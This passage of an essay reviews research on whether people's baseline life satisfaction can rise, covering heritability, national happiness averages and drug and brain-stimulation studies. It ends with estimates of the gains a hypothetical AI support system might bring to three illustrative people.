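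Many people also have a high baseline. De Vries, Middeldorp and Bartels (2026), in *Living happily ever after*, followed 16,030 members of a Dutch twin register for 8 to 20 years. Between 82% and 93% rated their lives highly in every survey they answered, depending on the cut-off for a high rating. These figures may be slightly high, because people who kept answering were slightly happier than those who stopped. Still, for most participants, a gain would mean going from good to better.

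Even so, some people's baselines move a long way. *Life Satisfaction Set Point* (Fujita and Diener, 2005) used data from 3,608 Germans who rated their lives every year from 1984 to 2000. It compared each person's average in the first five years with their average in the last five. The two differed significantly for 24% of people, by 2.2 points on average, and almost 9% of the whole sample moved by 3 points or more. One participant's average rose from 4.8 to 7.2, and another's fell from 5.0 to 2.4.

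Life satisfaction fell significantly for 18% of people and rose significantly for only 6%. If nobody's baseline had moved, chance would still have produced significant changes in about 5%, half of them upwards, so the share with a real rise may be closer to 3% or 4%. Some of the falls may not be real either, if people became stricter in how they used the scale. These changes happened without any programme to make people happier, so they don't show how many people could become more satisfied with good help.

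### Why heritability sets no ceiling

Height is more heritable than wellbeing, at around 80% in twin studies, yet people have become much taller. According to *Are We Reaching the Limits of Homo sapiens?*, women born in 1996 were on average 8.3 cm taller as adults than women born in 1896, and men were 8.8 cm taller. Genes can't have changed that much in a century, so better food and health must explain most of it.

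Heritability concerns differences between people, so it doesn't change when everyone improves by the same amount. If better food made every child in a country grow 8 cm taller, the tall families would still be taller than the others, and the heritability of height would stay the same. Likewise, a change that made everyone a point more satisfied with life would not alter the heritability of life satisfaction. Height has recently levelled off in the tallest populations, so there may be a limit, but no one could have predicted it from the 80% heritability of height.

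Heritability can also differ between groups and ages. In *Stability and Change in Wellbeing Throughout Adolescence*, a study of twins, heritability was about 50% in the first two surveys and 26% in the third, when participants were 16 to 22. The age ranges overlapped, so this doesn't prove that heritability falls with age.

Genes may also affect wellbeing through things people can change. A sociable child makes friends more easily, and the friends make the child happier. Someone born less sociable could get part of the same benefit from help meeting people.

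### Is 40% of happiness a choice?

A popular claim is that genes determine 50% of happiness, circumstances 10%, and people's own activities the other 40%. It comes from *Pursuing Happiness* (Lyubomirsky, Sheldon and Schkade, 2005), which also reported the often-cited kindness experiment. *Pursuing Happiness* took the 50% and 10% figures from earlier research and suggested that intentional activity might account for as much as the remaining 40%. Self-help authors and coaches then told people that they could control 40% of their happiness.

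Brown and Rohrer (2019), in *Easy as (Happiness) Pie?*, traced the 10% to American surveys from the early 1970s. That figure seems to cover only a few characteristics, such as age, income, race and marital status. When they reanalysed the surveys with 15 to 18 circumstances, they got 18% to 26% using the original method and 2% to 18% using a more modern one.

The variation that genes and circumstances don't explain includes errors in the ratings as well as the effects of people's choices. If error accounts for 20% of the total variation, only 20% is left for activities. The categories also overlap, because the inclination to exercise or persevere with a goal is partly heritable.

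Even correct percentages wouldn't show how much anyone could gain. Suppose a new habit adds 2 points to the life satisfaction of everyone who adopts it, and ratings would otherwise have a standard deviation of 2. The habit accounts for 20% of the variance in life satisfaction if half the population adopts it, but none if everyone does, even though the average has then risen by 2 points.

Sheldon and Lyubomirsky (2019), in *Revisiting the Sustainable Happiness Model and Pie Chart*, accepted most of the criticism. They wrote that 40% was "likely an over-estimate" and that the effects of activities tend to be smaller than they first believed. They still hold that people can raise their wellbeing and keep it raised through what they do, if they put in the effort.

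They also argue that trials underestimate how much activities help, because they assign people to things they may not want to do. In an eight-month study, people who had signed up for a "happiness intervention" gained more than people who had signed up for "cognitive exercises". This was true only of those who then did gratitude or optimism exercises, not those who listed their recent activities, so expecting to become happier wasn't enough. But people chose which advert to answer, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. A system that offered a choice of activities might raise wellbeing more than the trials did, though probably not many times more.

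Sheldon and Lyubomirsky now suggest that each person has a range of possible wellbeing instead of a single set point. We can roughly estimate the width of that range from the German data. In Fujita and Diener's study, the average participant's yearly ratings varied around their own mean with a standard deviation of 1.28 points. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the better half of a person's years would average about 1 point (0.8 × 1.28) above their mean. Someone whose every year was as good as that average would therefore gain about a point at most, because some of the variation is measurement error.

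### The highest averages

National averages show the levels of wellbeing that whole populations have reached. In the 2026 World Happiness Report, Finland had the highest average on the Cantril ladder (7.764) and Afghanistan the lowest (1.446), according to Guinness World Records' *Happiest country*. The gap of 6.3 points is nine times the average drop that goes with losing a job.

Genetic differences probably don't explain most of that gap, because national averages can change much faster than genes. Brown and Rohrer point out that the Greek average fell from 6.3 to 4.9 within about seven years, during the country's financial crisis. The 2025 edition of the World Happiness Report lists 19 countries whose averages rose by a point or more between 2005–2010 and 2022–2024, including 12 in Central and Eastern Europe. Togo gained almost 1.4 points after coming last in 2013.

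Finland's score therefore suggests that a country can average near 8, and that poorer or troubled countries could gain several points if their conditions became as good as Finland's. It is less encouraging for countries that are already rich. No country has shown how to raise its average from 7.8 to 9, and over the same period scores fell significantly in 15 western industrial countries and rose significantly in only four.

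Some small, poor societies also report high average life satisfaction. Eric Galbraith and colleagues (2024), in *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with limited incomes*, surveyed 2,966 people in Indigenous and local communities at 19 sites worldwide. Most of the sites had estimated incomes below $1,000 per person a year. Average life satisfaction was 6.8 out of 10. The lowest site averaged 5.1, and four sites averaged above 8.

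So a community can be very satisfied with life on little money, perhaps because of close relationships or contact with nature. Money can still help, since cash transfers raise poor people's wellbeing in trials. The sites weren't a random sample of poor communities, and people there may judge their lives by a different standard. Their scores also aren't directly comparable with Finland's, because Galbraith and colleagues asked about life satisfaction instead of using the ladder question. In a 2024 experiment by August Nilsson and colleagues, the ladder question made British adults think more about power and wealth than other wordings did, so it may favour rich countries.

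Countries rank differently on positive emotions than on life evaluations. Of the ten countries with the most frequent positive emotions in the 2025 World Happiness Report, six were in Latin America, three in Southeast Asia and one in Africa. A population with Finland's life evaluations and these countries' frequency of positive emotions would be better off on the two measures together than any existing population, but nobody knows whether the conditions behind both can exist in one place.

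A scale that ends at 10 also hides some gains. Suppose four people rate their lives 7, 8, 9 and 10, and each then improves by what would be 2 points on a longer scale. They can only answer 9, 10, 10 and 10, so their average rises by 1.25 points instead of 2. The scale also can't record lives better than the best life people can now imagine. A country that averages 7.8 can gain at most 2.2 points because the scale ends at 10, not because of any known limit on human wellbeing.

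### Could biology shift the baseline?

If genes influence people's baselines through the brain, a drug or device might change those baselines directly. The evidence for this is much stronger in people with a disorder than in healthy people.

Antidepressants reduce symptoms in people with depression by about 0.3 standard deviations more than a placebo, according to a 2018 review of 522 trials by Andrea Cipriani and colleagues. They do less for people who are already well. Brian Knutson and colleagues gave 51 healthy volunteers either the antidepressant paroxetine or a placebo for four weeks. The drug reduced unpleasant feelings but didn't increase pleasant ones. In a later trial with 66 healthy volunteers, Christelle Langley and colleagues found that at least three weeks of escitalopram, another antidepressant, made people respond less to reward and punishment in a learning task. That might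 help explain why some patients say the drugs dull their emotions. Neither trial lasted long enough to show a change in baseline wellbeing.

Psychedelics have produced more striking reports. Roland Griffiths and colleagues gave psilocybin, the active ingredient in magic mushrooms, to 36 healthy volunteers. Fourteen months later, 64% said the session had made them at least moderately happier or more satisfied with life. By then everyone had taken the drug, so there was no comparison group, and the volunteers were judging the effect from memory. About a third felt strong fear during the session.

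Expectations are a serious problem in this research because people can usually tell whether they have taken a psychedelic. Balázs Szigeti and colleagues studied 191 people who took very small doses or placebos at home, using a procedure that let them hide from themselves which capsules were which. Wellbeing improved about equally with the drug and the placebo. This doesn't rule out a benefit from large doses, but a lasting gain in healthy people remains unproven.

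Brain stimulation can produce intense feelings. In the 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to stimulate parts of their brains. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge argues that such electrodes may mostly create wanting rather than pleasure. Matthis Synofzik and colleagues describe a German patient with an electrode for obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety who became happier at higher settings. He later asked his doctors for a higher setting to feel happier still, and they refused.

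One man's mood at a clinic is weak evidence about lasting wellbeing, and electrodes have a mixed record even as a treatment. In a trial of 90 severely depressed patients, Paul Holtzheimer and colleagues found that 20% improved substantially after six months of stimulation, compared with 17% of patients whose devices were switched off. No long trial has tested whether implants make healthy people happier, and one is unlikely soon because of the risks of brain surgery.

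The most suggestive genetic case is Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who feels almost no pain. In 2019 Abdella Habib and colleagues reported that she scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression. She has two genetic variants that reduce the activity of FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, which the body produces and which acts on the same receptors as cannabis. She also has memory lapses and often burns or cuts herself without noticing.

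Her case shows that a person can live a long and active life with very little anxiety. It doesn't show how much of her good mood comes from the variants, or that anyone could safely copy them. Drugs that block the same enzyme have so far been disappointing as painkillers. In a French trial in 2016, one such drug killed a volunteer and put others in hospital, probably because it also affected other enzymes. In a small trial by Leah Mayo and colleagues, healthy people who took a different drug of this kind for ten days felt less upset under stress. This is a real effect, but it isn't evidence of a higher baseline.

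Editing the genes of ordinary people is even more speculative. Røysamb and colleagues describe a study that searched the DNA of 298,420 people and found three locations linked to wellbeing, which together explained only a small part of the differences between people. If the rest of the genetic influence is spread over very many variants, there may be no single edit that would do for most people what Cameron's variants seem to do for her.

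### Estimates for three people

No biological treatment has been shown to raise healthy people's baselines, so a realistic estimate has to assume only ordinary help. The estimates below are for a hypothetical AI system that people choose to use for five years. It would help them keep up useful habits, get them into treatment and connect them with money from a charity or government. Nobody has tested such a system, so the estimates combine results from trials of its parts. They compare each person with someone similar who doesn't get the help.

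Helen has a secure job, good health and close friends, and rates her life 7.5. The system mainly helps by keeping her doing a wellbeing exercise worth about 0.4 points. If she does it for all five years and never gets used to it, she gains 2 wellbeing-years. If she does it a quarter of the time, she gains 0.5. She may gain nothing, as in the British trial of AI advice. She could gain more if the system led her to a job or friendship that changed her life, but no trial shows how often that would happen.

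Mark has untreated depression and rates his life 4.5. If the system only provides a therapy chatbot, he gains about 0.4 wellbeing-years before the effect fades. If it gets him into a full course of therapy that works as well as in the British trial, he gains about 3, assuming the last measured benefit continues into the fifth year. If the two outcomes are equally likely, his expected gain is about 1.7. Mark might respond better than the patients in that trial, who had already tried antidepressants. But he might also be more likely to recover without help, which would reduce the gain from treatment.

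Grace lives in extreme poverty in Malawi and rates her life 4. The system gets her $1,000 a year for five years. The first payment produces about 0.7 wellbeing-years within that time. If each later payment helps as much as the first, the total is about 2.5, because later payments have less of the five years in which to help. If the later payments add nothing, the total stays at 0.7. Most of the gain comes from the money, so the system would achieve little for Grace if nobody funded the payments. The American cash trial found far less benefit from much larger payments, so this estimate doesn't apply to poor people everywhere.

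| Person | Help | Low estimate, wellbeing-years over five years | Middle estimate | High estimate | Middle estimate as an average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helen, comfortable | A wellbeing exercise | 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Mark, depressed | A chatbot or a course of therapy | 0.4 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Grace, in extreme poverty | $1,000 a year | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 0.3 |

Each range is a judgement about the average gain for many people in the same position, not a statistical margin of error. If Mark's depression would otherwise have lasted for years, successful treatment might raise his life satisfaction by 2 points or more, while another patient might gain nothing. The middle estimates for Mark and Grace are about three times Helen's, but the ranges overlap a lot.

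### Why the effects can't simply be added

We can't estimate how high Helen's wellbeing could go by adding up the published effects of different interventions. Those estimates include about 0.4 points for a typical wellbeing exercise, 0.6 for kindness, 0.7 for the Flourish app and 0.8 for therapy. Adding them all to her 7.5 would give 10, which is not believable, even if each study were right about its own participants.

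Different kinds of help often work on the same problem. If therapy lifts Mark's depression, an exercise that also reduces low mood will help him less. The 0.8-point gain from therapy was measured in depressed patients, so Helen, who isn't depressed, may not gain as much. Some of the measured effects probably come partly from expecting to improve, and people may get that benefit only once, however many programmes they join. Someone with only ten spare minutes a day also won't have time for four different exercises.

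Two interventions together can sometimes raise wellbeing by more than the sum of their separate effects. Treatment for depression might give someone the energy to look for work, and a job could then help them stay well. To test for this, researchers need trials with four groups, in which people get the first intervention, the second, both or neither. Johannes Haushofer and colleagues ran such a trial with 5,756 people in rural Kenya, using a cash transfer of about $1,000 and a five-week course of therapy. A year later, people who got the cash had higher psychological wellbeing than the comparison group, but therapy alone had no measurable effect, and both together did about as well as cash alone. Adding therapy's usual effect to that of cash would therefore have overestimated the combined gain.
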